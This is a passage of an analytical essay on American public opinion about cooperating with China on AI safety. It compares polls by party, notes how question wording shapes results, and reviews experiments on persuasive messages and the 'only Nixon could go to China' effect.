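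Sanders's meeting with Chinese scientists also drew some criticism. PulseAugur's *Bernie Sanders calls for global AI treaty to curb runaway technology*, a short automated summary, reports that some American officials questioned working with China on AI governance, but it doesn't name or quote them. This is weak evidence, and doubting the wisdom of a meeting is much milder than calling Sanders a Chinese agent. Sanders did not play down the meeting. He opened his May statement with the scientists' warning and used it to support talks that Trump himself was about to hold.

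Connor Leahy, whose group advised Sanders, responds to the case for winning the AI race with a question about the technology. If AI keeps getting stronger and nobody can control it, he asked in the Los Angeles Times, "How does that go well?" This is a reasonable answer to the objection that a slowdown would please China, because an outcome can please a rival and still be good for the United States. It would be less persuasive to someone who suspects the speaker's motives.

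Khanna's approach protects better against that suspicion. A critic would struggle to portray him as Beijing's friend when his letters to Chinese companies accuse them of serving the Chinese army and stealing American technology. The House Democrats were gentler, but they too acknowledged their many disagreements with China before describing the common danger. But a Chinese official reading Khanna's letters might see the accusations first and the offer second, as *Global Times* did with Amodei's essay.

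The most serious suspicion a member of Congress raised in November concerned chip sales. Moolenaar wanted to know how far an alleged Chinese spy had influenced Nvidia's thinking, and whether that had affected American policy on AI and export controls. These were questions for an investigation, and Nvidia had promised to cooperate with it. Nvidia's critics and AI safety campaigners often agree about chips, so the affair does not directly hurt people who want a safety agreement. But it could make private contact between American AI companies and Chinese experts look worse, including the unofficial dialogues.

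Wyden's attack on Trump shows that Republicans can face the same sort of accusation. Wyden said the president was weakening national security in return for small Chinese promises, and he could say the same about an AI agreement that required American companies to slow down. Trump is partly protected because he insists that America must win and is tightening chip controls. If a Democratic president proposed the same incident channel, many more Republicans would probably repeat Blumenthal's doubts.

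## What do Republican and Democratic voters say about cooperating with China?

In September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, YouGov asked 1,000 registered voters to choose between working with China to reduce the risks of AI and developing AI as fast as possible. Eighty-five percent chose working with China, including about three-quarters of Republicans. Few Republicans in Congress have publicly spoken so favorably about cooperation. But pollsters very rarely ask about China and AI safety together, and many polls that advocates could cite as support for cooperation asked about something else.

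The differences matter because a voter can hold one of these views without the others. Someone may want more trade with China but tighter controls on chips, strict AI rules at home but no deal with Beijing, or a treaty among democracies that excludes China. The two parties are also much further apart on some of these subjects than on others.

### Cooperation with China in general

Since 2006 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a research organization, has asked Americans to choose between "friendly cooperation and engagement" with China and actively limiting the growth of its power. The Council's *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (2025) reports that 53 percent chose cooperation in July 2025, up from 40 percent a year earlier. Most of the increase came from Democrats, 66 percent of whom chose cooperation, compared with 33 percent of Republicans. That is the widest partisan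 gap since the Council began asking the question.

*As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) reports that the overall share favoring cooperation had reached 57 percent by July 2026. Among Republicans, 63 percent of those who identify with Trump's MAGA movement wanted to limit China's power, while 57 percent of the rest wanted cooperation. MAGA supporters made up 61 percent of Republicans in the survey, so about 44 percent of all Republicans probably chose cooperation. The share among Democrats was between 64 and 72 percent, which suggests that the gap between the parties has shrunk to between 20 and 28 points.

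None of this shows what voters want on AI. NPR's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (May 2026) reported that 62 percent opposed significantly cutting trade with China, but 7 in 10 wanted to bar American companies from selling it sensitive technology. Many people evidently want to buy Chinese goods without selling China advanced chips.

One question in the 2025 Chicago Council survey, about how important it is to work with China "on issues of common concern", comes closer to the shared-threat message. The parties were even further apart on this question, with two-thirds of Democrats calling such cooperation very important, compared with 23 percent of Republicans. Republicans' top priority was keeping America's technological edge, which 68 percent of them called very important. The other 77 percent of Republicans are not necessarily against cooperating on common concerns,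 because they include any who consider it somewhat important.

Just after the Shenzhen summit, YouGov's *Americans are divided about Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026) found that 28 percent of Americans considered China an enemy, 32 percent considered it unfriendly, and only 4 percent called it an ally. Unless the September and November samples were very different, many Americans distrust China but would still work with it on AI, as advocates of the shared-threat message hope.

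### Caution, even if China gains

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that it would give China the lead, so several pollsters have asked voters to choose between safety and speed. Voters nearly always choose safety, but Republicans choose it less often when pollsters plainly state its possible downsides.

In a Fox News poll reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach that manages AI's risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The careful option had no stated downside, so a voter who thought careful American companies would stay ahead anyway could choose it without giving anything up. Gallup's 2025 question did include a downside, slower development, and 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans still preferred safety rules.

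In June 2024, the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates a more cautious approach to AI, polled voters on whether they preferred a "careful controlled approach" or being the first country with extremely powerful AI. According to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, 75 percent of Republicans and 75 percent of Democrats chose the careful approach. But the question described that approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so voters who mainly fear China also had good reason to choose it.

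Other pollsters have asked voters whether they would support AI safeguards even if China gained ground as a result. In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked about stricter AI rules that might cede the American lead to China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority still wanted the rules, and that more Republicans supported than opposed them, though by a smaller margin than Democrats. A month later, Politico asked Trump's voters to choose between safe, well-regulated AI "even if that means China develops faster" and beating China with fewer safeguards. *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) reports that 54 percent of his non-MAGA voters chose safety, while MAGA voters split 42 to 42.

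Politico returned to the subject in September, after the Hugging Face break-in and in the week of Amodei's essay. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's finding that 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The same respondents were split on whether it would be acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. These answers can be consistent. A person may see a real possibility of disaster but put it at 2 percent, or may think that slowing down alone would not prevent it because somebody else would build the dangerous system.

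Most Americans seem to want both safe AI and a lead over China. In a Quinnipiac University poll at the end of September, 81 percent said safety should take priority over staying ahead in innovation, and 69 percent said it was important to keep competing with China, according to Elbalad News' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Nearly half wanted powerful AI to develop more slowly until its safety could be assessed, and another 30 percent wanted a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found in mid-September that most Americans wanted to slow AI down and most wanted the United States to develop it faster than China. The easiest way to slow down and stay ahead would be for China to slow down too.

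Republicans and Democrats disagree less about keeping AI under human control than about whether it is developing too fast. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago. About three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. Most people in both parties, and about 8 in 10 adults overall, thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half of adults said competing with China was highly important, and Republicans were more likely to say so than Democrats.

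The AI Policy Institute found even closer agreement in June 2026, when 87 percent of Democrats and 82 percent of Republicans agreed that Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI. But the wording made agreement easy. The statement, as printed in the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), asserts that there is "a serious risk" of losing control before saying that Congress should ensure that someone deals with it, and it mentions no drawbacks or opposing view. Congress could also address the risk through domestic rules alone, such as required tests before release. In the same survey, about three-quarters of each party put keeping powerful AI from America's enemies ahead of giving developers freedom to innovate, so people who worry about losing control of AI may also want to keep China as far from it as possible.

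All of these questions are about American restraint alone, so they don't measure support for cooperation. The shared-threat message is that each country should hold back only if the other does. A MAGA voter who rejects safety "even if that means China develops faster" might therefore accept a deal that slows China too, while a Democrat who chooses safety on those terms may have no interest in negotiating with Beijing.

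Questions about losing the lead also assume that the United States has one. Policymakers in both parties generally believe it does, but Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that only 12 percent of adults thought the United States was more advanced than China in AI, while 36 percent thought China was ahead and a third were unsure. More Democrats (43 percent) than Republicans (30 percent) thought China was ahead. People who think this may find "ceding the lead" easier to accept because they believe it has already happened.

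Democrats may also think they have less to lose from China's rise. In Carnegie Endowment's *What Americans Think About American Power Today* (2026), 62 percent of respondents said their lives would not get worse if China became more powerful than the United States. Most Democrats agreed, but most Republicans expected their lives to get worse. If Republican voters reason like the countries in the worked example, they would need stronger assurances about China than Democrats would, even if both parties feared AI equally. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found that the threat of Chinese leadership in AI can weaken support for restrictions.

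### International agreements on AI

The University of Maryland's surveys show the strongest bipartisan support for binding international rules. In 2024, its Program for Public Consultation found that 84 percent of Democrats and 71 percent of Republicans favored an international agency to regulate large-scale AI projects. Such an agency is much closer to what ControlAI wants than anything Trump and Xi have discussed.

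A year later the University of Maryland asked about a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person deciding, and an international agency to enforce the ban. 77 percent of Democrats and 75 percent of Republicans supported it, although overall support had fallen from 81 percent in 2024 to 74 percent. This support is more impressive because the proposal included an enforcement agency, and verification is the hardest part of most proposals for limiting AI. But the ban would cover only one type of weapon, so American companies could still build any civilian model they liked.

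Maryland's researchers call these surveys public consultations. Respondents read a short briefing and arguments on both sides before they answer. This is a good way to find out what voters might think after some reflection, but a voter who hears about a treaty in a campaign advertisement won't have read the briefing.

Fox News asked a simpler question in May 2026, and the answers split much more along party lines. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 51 percent of voters wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on regulating AI, while 49 percent wanted it to act independently. Six in 10 Democrats favored coordination, and 6 in 10 Republicans favored independence.

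Three weeks later, the AI Policy Institute asked about working with other countries on "shared safety standards" for the most advanced AI. Overall, 55 percent were in favor and 26 percent against. Support was 55 percent among Democrats, 49 percent among Republicans and 60 percent among independents. The institute's summary, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), omits independents from this breakdown, so the two figures it gives average only 52 percent. Weighting all three groups by their share of the sample gives about 55 percent.

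The larger problem is that respondents could reasonably have concluded from the question that China would not take part. The argument in favor was that "coordinating with allies" would make standards more effective. The argument against was that agreements could slow American progress while "adversaries like China" carried on without restrictions. The institute's own chart also labels the item as coordination with allies. The 55 percent is therefore not good evidence of support for working with China.

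The two spring polls show how much wording can matter to Republicans. Excluding those who were unsure, about 60 percent of Republicans supported shared standards in the institute's poll, but only about 40 percent chose coordination in the Fox poll. Democratic support was similar in both polls, at about 66 and 60 percent respectively. The institute compared the standards to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation safety, which sound practical and familiar. Fox offered the alternative of acting independently, which many conservatives like for its own sake. The two pollsters also recruited their samples differently, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

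### Cooperation with China on AI

The September YouGov poll is the best available evidence, because it named both China and the risks of AI. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, commissioned it with ReThink Media, which helps advocacy groups with communications. YouGov interviewed voters from 10 to 14 September, so Amodei published his essay halfway through. China Review News Agency's *民意反差：八成美國人贊成美中AI安全合作* (2026) gives the fullest account of the results:

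- 85 percent chose cooperation with China to reduce AI risks over the fastest possible progress.
- 83 percent supported engagement with China to prevent a nuclear arms race.
- 82 percent supported common American and Chinese safety rules to make it less likely that anyone uses new technology to create or modify dangerous germs.
- 79 percent said that working with China against catastrophic threats from nuclear weapons, AI and bioterrorism serves American national security.

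Democrats were clearly more supportive than Republicans throughout, but about three-quarters of Republicans also favored cooperation. A year earlier, only a third of Republicans had preferred friendly cooperation with China in general.

The first result is less clear than it looks because the agency describes the choice in two ways. In one, voters choose between working with China and winning the AI race as soon as possible. In the other, the cooperative option also includes the United States managing AI's risks responsibly. If respondents saw the second version, those who wanted careful AI development without working with China had no suitable answer, and they probably chose the cooperative option because it included responsible management.

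In the Fox News poll of December 2025, 8 in 10 voters already preferred caution to racing when the cautious option didn't involve China, which suggests that a general preference for caution could account for much of the 85 percent. The new poll suggests that adding China to the cautious option loses little support. If cooperation with Beijing were as unpopular as some politicians fear, the total would probably have fallen well below 80 percent. But the poll doesn't show that 85 percent of voters actively want to work with China.

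NTI has presented the result more simply. A headline reproduced in its *Americans Across Party Lines Want the U.S. to Keep Nuclear Limits* says 85 percent of registered voters "support the United States working with China to mitigate AI risks". The headline omits the alternative of developing AI as fast as possible, which few voters want under any circumstances. Someone can prefer cooperation to an all-out race and still have serious doubts about cooperation.

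The result on national security does not depend on an unpopular alternative, but the question combines three dangers. A voter with no opinion about AI might answer yes because of nuclear weapons, which American presidents have negotiated over with rivals for decades. The question about germs is more specific and names both countries. Its result would be the most convincing of the four if the question mentioned AI, but it refers only to new technology. It is also about misuse, not limits on what companies may build.

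The poll also asked how Americans should regard China in AI development. Only 34 percent said as a rival, ranging from 15 percent of voters under 30 to 46 percent of those aged 65 and over. If YouGov asked everyone both questions, at least 19 percent of voters must have called China a rival and also chosen to work with it, since 34 and 85 add up to 119. That would be more than half of those who see China as a rival.

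Different wording may explain why Politico's September poll, published the same week, seems to contradict this one. Politico's respondents were split, but they were asked about slowing down and potentially falling behind, whereas NTI didn't mention falling behind. Voters may welcome restraint if China shares it but dislike it otherwise. That would fit all the autumn polls, including the CBS finding that most people want AI to slow down and America to stay ahead. This is a guess, because NTI didn't tell respondents that China would slow down either.

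Republicans' answers also seem inconsistent with the Fox poll in May, when only about 4 in 10 wanted to coordinate with other countries in general. Republicans probably don't prefer working with China to working with countries such as Britain and Japan. More likely, they were rejecting the other option in each poll, which was giving up American independence in May and developing AI as fast as possible in September. Trump's preparations to host Xi may also have made cooperation more acceptable to his supporters.

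### The questions side by side

The table lists the polls that reported results by party or by a group within a party. The percentages are for the option described in the third column.

| Poll and date | Sample | What respondents supported | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **China in general** | | | | |
| Chicago Council on Global Affairs, July 2025 | 2,148 adults | Friendly cooperation instead of limiting China's power | 66% | 33% |
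| Kafura for the Chicago Council, July 2026 | Adults | The same | 72% of liberals, 64% of others | 57% of non-MAGA; 63% of MAGA prefer limiting China |
| **Caution** | | | | |
| AI Policy Institute in TIME, June 2024 | 1,040 people | A careful approach instead of being first | 75% | 75% |
| Gallup, 2025 | Adults | Safety rules, even if development is slower | 88% | 79% |
| Politico, May 2026 | Trump voters | Safe AI, even if China develops faster | Not applicable | 54% of non-MAGA, 42% of MAGA |
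| **Agreements** | | | | |
| Program for Public Consultation, 2024 | 3,610 registered voters | An international agency for large AI projects | 84% | 71% |
| University of Maryland, 2025 | Adults | A treaty against autonomous weapons, with enforcement | 77% | 75% |
| Balara for Fox News, May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | Coordinating with other countries instead of acting alone | About 60% | About 40% |
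| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Shared safety standards with other countries | 55% | 49% |
| **China and AI** | | | | |
| NTI and ReThink Media, September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Working with China on AI risks instead of maximum speed | Higher than Republicans | About 75% |

Republican support runs from 33 to 79 percent, a much wider range than among Democrats, so an advocate can easily find a number to argue that Republicans favor cooperation or that they oppose it. The partisan gap does not simply grow as proposals become more ambitious. The parties differed by 2 points on a treaty with an enforcement agency, but by 33 on the vague idea of friendly cooperation with China. The word "friendly" may put off Republicans who would accept a hard-headed bargain.

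### Who paid, and how reliable are the party figures?

Several of the polls most favorable to caution or cooperation come from organizations that want those results. The AI Policy Institute wrote and ran its own questionnaire. NTI and ReThink Media hired YouGov, an established pollster, but clients usually have a say in the questions. The answers may still be accurate, but the sponsors' interest is a reason to read the wording closely and to give more weight to findings that a pollster with no stake in AI policy has repeated.

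The broad preference for caution passes that test. Fox News uses one Democratic and one Republican polling firm, and its results agree with those of the institute and Quinnipiac. Support for working with China on AI has not yet passed, because of the polls here, only NTI's offered that option. The Chicago Council has no obvious stake in AI and receives funding for its survey from the Crown family and the Korea Foundation, but its questions about China don't mention AI.

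The pollsters also found respondents differently. Fox drew a random sample from a national voter file and reached most people by telephone. The AI Policy Institute used volunteer online panels, then weighted the answers to match the electorate by age, education, past vote and other traits. Weighting can't correct for everything that makes someone join a panel. The institute points to a 2023 test in which YouGov asked some of the institute's questions and got similar answers, but YouGov's panel also consists of volunteers, so the test didn't compare volunteers with a random sample.

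Party figures are less precise than totals because they come from fewer respondents. AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) lists 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans in its June sample. The institute gives a margin of error of 4.2 points for the whole sample, which implies about 7 points for each party on a question that splits respondents evenly. The margin for the difference between the parties is about 10 points.

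So the 6-point gap on shared standards could be zero or as large as 16 points. Republican support, reported at 49 percent, could be a clear majority or a clear minority. The widest gap the institute reports, 11 points on export controls, barely exceeds the margin of error. The institute calls partisan differences on its questions "negligible", but its sample is too small to distinguish a negligible difference from a moderate one.

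The gap in the 2025 Chicago Council survey is far too large to be due to sampling error. If a third of its 2,148 respondents were Republicans, the margin of error for Republicans would be about 4 points. The margin for NTI's party figures would be perhaps 5 or 6 points, so a Republican figure of about 75 percent would still mean a large majority. More interviews would improve the NTI poll only slightly, much less than a better question would.

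### What pollsters have not asked

None of these polls asked about the central proposal of people like Leahy and Khanna, which is that the United States limit its most advanced AI if China accepts the same limit and inspectors can check that both comply. The closest questions were about a treaty on weapons, an international agency (with no mention of China), and a choice between cooperation and maximum speed. Voters might support the full proposal by a wide margin, but their answers to those questions, even taken together, don't show whether they would.

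The polls also did not measure what American voters would give up for a deal. To get inspectors into Chinese data centers, the United States would probably have to let them into its own, and Beijing might ask for easier access to chips. In 2025 the Chicago Council found that 83 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats wanted to ban sales of sensitive technology to China. A deal that relaxed chip controls could therefore lose support from voters in both parties who favor cooperation in principle. Voters who expect China to cheat would also want to know what would happen if it did.

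The polls give little evidence of which danger voters want the two countries to address. The computer scientist Brian O'Neill, presenting Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), noted that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival, but that Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others. If worry about misuse is also why they favor working with China, they may want a joint effort against terrorists and hackers and have no settled view on limiting superintelligence. *Americans Say AI Benefits Are Not Worth the Risks* (El Baz and Bach, 2026) reports that half of Americans call AI a critical threat to the country's vital interests, but this finding doesn't show what sort of threat they have in mind.

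None of these pollsters also asked about two more modest steps that governments have taken, the incident channel and the Shenzhen agreement on military decisions that Bessent described. Both would probably be popular, since they require little sacrifice. Asking about the channel would also show whether many Democrats share Blumenthal's doubts about talking to Beijing.

An experiment could answer some of this. A pollster could describe one agreement to limit the most dangerous AI, with the same inspections and the same costs, and tell a third of respondents that the partners are American allies, a third that the partners include China, and a third that China is the only partner. Comparing the groups would show how much naming China reduces support in each party. With about 1,000 Republicans and 1,000 Democrats, the pollster could detect differences of around 8 points within a party.

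## Does voters' support survive counterarguments and party loyalty?

In September 2026, 85 percent of voters preferred working with China on AI risks to developing AI as fast as possible, but the question did not mention that America might fall behind. Most voters have probably given the subject little thought, and people change such opinions fairly easily when they hear the other side or learn where their party's leaders stand. In a debate over a treaty to limit AI, opponents would say that China was going to win the race or cheat, and many voters would want to know what the president thought before making up their minds.

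Politicians in both parties already use the first of these arguments. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican saying "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence", and calls the fear of falling behind a powerful political argument against regulating AI. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said America had to beat China, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, said "we want to win against China". Cantwell later signed the letter asking Trump to negotiate safety standards with Xi, so a politician can make the argument and still want a deal.

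Most Americans worry about China becoming the world leader in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent of 2,000 Americans surveyed in spring 2025 rated their concern at 6 or more out of 10, and 38 percent rated it 10. People more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership, but they were no more or less worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that this worry comes from people's general view of China. If so, advocates will not reduce it much by explaining the technology better.

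### The argument that China would win or cheat

America's New Majority Project put this argument to voters in the middle of a survey and measured what happened. The Republican polling firm McLaughlin & Associates and Gingrich360, a company associated with the former House speaker Newt Gingrich, interviewed 2,000 registered voters online from 11 to 14 May 2024. America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024) presents the questions in this order:

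1. Should policy let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, or limit its development? Only 19 percent chose speed, and 66 percent chose limits.
2. Slowing down could make China and its Communist Party the world leader in AI. Is that a greater risk to Americans than rapid development at home? China worried 43 percent more, and rapid development worried 36 percent more.
3. How much do you trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement limiting AI? The answer was "no trust" for 74 percent, while 14 percent had some trust and 4 percent a great deal.
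4. The first question again. This time 33 percent chose speed and 50 percent chose limits.

The lead for limits therefore shrank from 47 points to 17. The table shows which groups changed their answers and how much each group distrusts China.

| Group | As quickly as possible | Limits on development | No trust in China's compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All voters | 19% → 33% | 66% → 50% | 74% |
| Republicans | 19% → 35% | 66% → 50% | 82% |
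| Democrats | 24% → 36% | 64% → 50% | 66% |
| Independents | 14% → 26% | 67% → 51% | 74% |
| Baby boomers and older | 14% → 30% | 73% → 52% | 89% |
| Generation X | 16% → 36% | 65% → 46% | 83% |
| Millennials | 25% → 33% | 60% → 50% | 65% |
| Generation Z | 34% → 35% | 55% → 53% | 30% |

Democrats changed their answers almost as much as Republicans, and the two parties ended up with the same level of support for limits. Age made a bigger difference than party. The youngest voters, who distrusted China least, barely changed their answers, while those over about 45 changed theirs a lot. This is consistent with the argument working mainly on people who already distrust China. But only about 300 respondents were under 30, and young voters liked fast development more than older voters did to begin with.

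The poll probably exaggerates how much of the change came from the argument. It had no control group of people who answered the first question twice without hearing about China in between. Some respondents may have changed their answers because being asked again suggested that they should, or because they had guessed what the sponsor hoped to hear. Respondents had also just answered a question about whether China would keep its word, so the poll can't separate fear of Chinese leadership from fear that China would cheat, though the sponsor attributes the whole shift to the prospect of Chinese leadership.

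Respondents also heard only one side, as nobody told them that a limit might bind China too, or that a Chinese AI beyond human control would endanger Americans whichever country was ahead. In the AI Policy Institute's poll a month later, which TIME reported, the careful option addressed worries about China, and three-quarters of each party chose it. The two polls differ too much for a meaningful comparison of their percentages, but voters in a real campaign would hear both sides.

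Even after hearing only the case for speed, just a third of voters chose rapid development, which America's New Majority Project acknowledges "is still a minority position". The poll is more than two years old and predates Mythos and the break-in at Hugging Face, but the April 2026 poll that Swartz described also found that a majority favored caution despite the risk of losing the lead. The argument about losing to China evidently weakens support for caution without reversing it.

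Those results concern limits on American AI. A joint agreement is meant to address the fear that China would win, so the fear that China would cheat is a more serious threat to support for it. In the worked example, a country that sees a high danger needs only a little more than a 20 percent chance that its rival is complying. A voter who does not trust China at all presumably puts the chance lower, so advocates would have to offer this voter convincing inspections.

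Voters who expect China to cheat can still want a treaty that makes cheating harder. America's New Majority Project asked whether voters trusted China to comply, but not whether they would support an agreement with inspectors, so the 74 percent who had no trust may include many potential supporters.

### Experiments with the message

A better way to measure persuasion is to give randomly chosen groups different messages and compare their answers. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe did this in a survey that they published in 2019, long before chatbots were popular. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the experiment. Everyone first read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. Some then read a short news article, which came in one of three versions:

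- A senior official on the National Security Council said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- The same warning about war appeared with a quote from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Zhang and Dafoe then asked about two policies and stated a drawback of each. One was investing more in military AI to keep up with China, even if it made the arms race worse. The other was working hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if America had to give up some of its advantages. This cooperation could include joint research or common safety standards.

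Americans weakly agreed with both building more military AI and cooperating. Their answers to the two questions were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05), so people who wanted more military AI were about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation. This is somewhat encouraging for advocates, whose message asks people to support cooperation and competition at once. But people who support cooperation in a survey may support the arms race it is meant to prevent just as much.

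Musk's warning was the only message with a detectable effect. It reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent, according to GovAI, but did not significantly increase support for cooperation. Hawking's appeal to common humanity did not detectably change either answer, although it sounds more like the usual case for working together. The call to stay ahead of China also had no detectable effect, perhaps because everyone had already read about an arms race before the articles began.

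Musk's and Hawking's messages both warned of a catastrophic war between the two countries, so it is unclear why only Musk's worked. The difference may be due to the speaker, the wording or chance. Because both messages were about war, they tested how people respond to a shared danger, but not to the danger of people losing control of AI. Zhang and Dafoe wanted future messages to explain that military investment could make cooperation less likely. That seems sensible, since most respondents had not seen a conflict between military investment and cooperation.

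Newer experiments study related questions but do not test the shared-threat message directly. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed some of 2,142 Americans a positive account of AI's effects on the environment. Those people then supported regulation less and subsidies for adopting AI more. Good news about AI that is unrelated to safety can therefore reduce voters' support for AI rules, and AI companies will have plenty of good news to advertise.

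*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans had no clear preference between national and international regulation of AI. People in Britain, Germany, India, Brazil and South Africa preferred international regulation, while Chinese respondents preferred national regulation. These results suggest that Americans could be persuaded either way, and that Xi would face little public pressure at home to accept a treaty.

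### Can a hawk sell a deal?

Voters also judge a proposal by who makes it. According to an old saying about American politics, only Nixon could go to China. Richard Nixon had spent his career attacking communism, so when he opened relations with Beijing in the early 1970s, few people could accuse him of being soft on it. By this logic, a hawk, a leader known for favoring force over diplomacy, can make peace more easily than a dove. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks, 2019) tested the idea with a scenario involving China.

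Mattes and Weeks surveyed 1,200 American adults in April and May 2017. Participants read about President Richards, a fictional leader in 2027 who faces very tense relations with China over the Arctic. He was randomly described as a hawk or a dove and, separately, as a Republican or a Democrat. In half the stories he withdrew American troops and canceled military exercises, and in the other half he changed nothing. Participants said whether they approved of his job performance. They then learned whether China had responded with friendship or taken advantage of the United States, and rated him again.

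Voters disapproved of making peace, especially when a dove did it. *Trump wants a deal with the Taliban* (Good Authority, 2020), Mattes and Weeks's summary of their results, reports that the withdrawal raised disapproval by about 35 points for a dove and 12 points for a hawk. When China took advantage of the gesture, both lost support, the dove more than the hawk. When China cooperated, the hawk's approval rose, but the dove still lost support.

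Participants' answers help explain the difference. They were more confident that peace was in the national interest when a hawk proposed it, and they saw a conciliatory hawk as a moderate. Something similar might happen with AI. A voter who knows little about inspections or computer chips could reasonably conclude that a deal is fairly safe if even a critic of China wants it.

Mattes and Weeks (2018) applied their results to Trump's talks with North Korea and thought he might have the advantage they had found for hawks. They named Barack Obama and Bernie Sanders as examples of doves who would have lost more public support. Sanders is now the senator asking for a treaty to ban superintelligence. If Trump wanted the same treaty, this evidence suggests he could propose it and lose less support than Sanders would.

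But voters may not see Trump as a hawk on China. The political scientists Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz doubted in 2018 that he had a hawk's advantage even with North Korea. In 2026 he tightened chip controls, but he also spoke warmly of his relationship with Xi. A voter who already thinks Trump is too friendly with Xi would see another agreement as in character.

In a follow-up study of 1,455 people in November 2019, Mattes and Weeks also found that Americans were more suspicious of reconciliation when the foreign leader was a hawk, because they doubted that the other country would keep its side of the bargain. Most voters expressed the same doubt about the Chinese Communist Party in 2024, and an American president's tough reputation would not necessarily remove it.

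President Richards also made a real concession when he withdrew troops, whereas Trump gives up almost nothing by agreeing to an incident channel and so needs little protection from critics. The experiment is more relevant to a slowdown, where the United States would make a sacrifice and then wait to see what China did.

### Did Republicans follow Trump in 2026?

A hawk with a good reputation might reassure voters of any party, but party loyalty can divide them. A loyal Republican adopts Trump's position because it is Trump's, and a Democrat may reject it for the same reason. If loyalty is strong, Republicans should have become more supportive of cooperation after Trump took up talks with Beijing in May 2026. The best evidence comes from pollsters who asked the same question more than once.

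| Question | Dates | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable view of China (Pew) | March 2025, March 2026 | 16% → 18% | 26% → 34% |
| China is an enemy (Pew) | Spring 2025, January 2026 | 45% → 44% | 22% → 14% |
| Friendly cooperation with China (Chicago Council) | July 2025, July 2026 | 33% → 43% | 66% → 72% of liberals, 64% of others |
| China is an enemy of democracy (Napolitan) | August 2022, May 2026 | 74% → 62% | 67% → 45% |

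The two questions in Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of China more positive again in 2026* (2026) provide a baseline because both surveys took place before the Beijing summit. Republican opinion had barely changed in the previous year. In January, The Star's *Rise in Republicans wary of China as bipartisan agreement lessens* (2026), based on a Chicago Council study of 50 years of polling, even reported that Republicans increasingly opposed friendly cooperation with China.

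By July, two months after the summit, Republican support for cooperation had risen by 10 points. Exame's *57% dos americanos defendem cooperação e diálogo com a China, aponta pesquisa* (2026) reports that this was its highest level since 2019. If about a third of each survey's respondents were Republicans, the margin of error for the change would be around 5 points, so the rise is probably not due to chance.

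The timing and order of the parties' shifts are consistent with party loyalty. Democrats had already become more supportive of cooperation by July 2025, when Trump was fighting a trade war with China. Republicans followed after he had changed course. But the surveys were a year apart, so Republicans could have changed their minds at any time in between, including before the summit.

Some of the change in public opinion came before Trump's visit. Third Way, a center-left think tank, polled 1,000 voters from 1 to 7 May, just before the visit. Sagatelova and Guha (2026), in *Americans Want to Outperform China, Not Fight It*, report that 69 percent wanted to work with China where the two countries' interests align, more than double the share three years before. They say that this view crosses party lines but give no figures by party. In Pew's surveys, the share of Republicans calling China an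 enemy fell from 59 percent in 2024 to 45 percent in 2025, well before Trump took up AI talks.

Several other explanations are plausible. The Business Times' *Are Americans really warming to China?* (2026) argues that Americans are tired of the costs of confrontation, and that fatigue would affect Republicans who pay higher prices because of tariffs as much as anyone else. A Korean news report, *'중국 10년전보다 더 존중받아', 미국인 57% 대중관계개선 필요* (최, 2026), says the Chicago Council itself could not tell whether people had come to think better of China or were reacting against Trump's policies. A reaction against Trump might explain why some non-MAGA Republicans changed their minds, but it would be an odd explanation for why his strongest supporters did.

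MAGA Republicans are still the most skeptical of cooperation. In July only 36 percent of them wanted it, compared with 57 percent of other Republicans. Kafura concludes that Trump's base has not embraced his new direction, but its support may have risen even though it is still low. If 36 percent of MAGA Republicans had also wanted cooperation in 2025, the figure for other Republicans that year would have been about 28 percent. It is hard to believe that other Republicans were less supportive than MAGA Republicans, so support probably rose among MAGA Republicans too, unless their share of the party changed a great deal.

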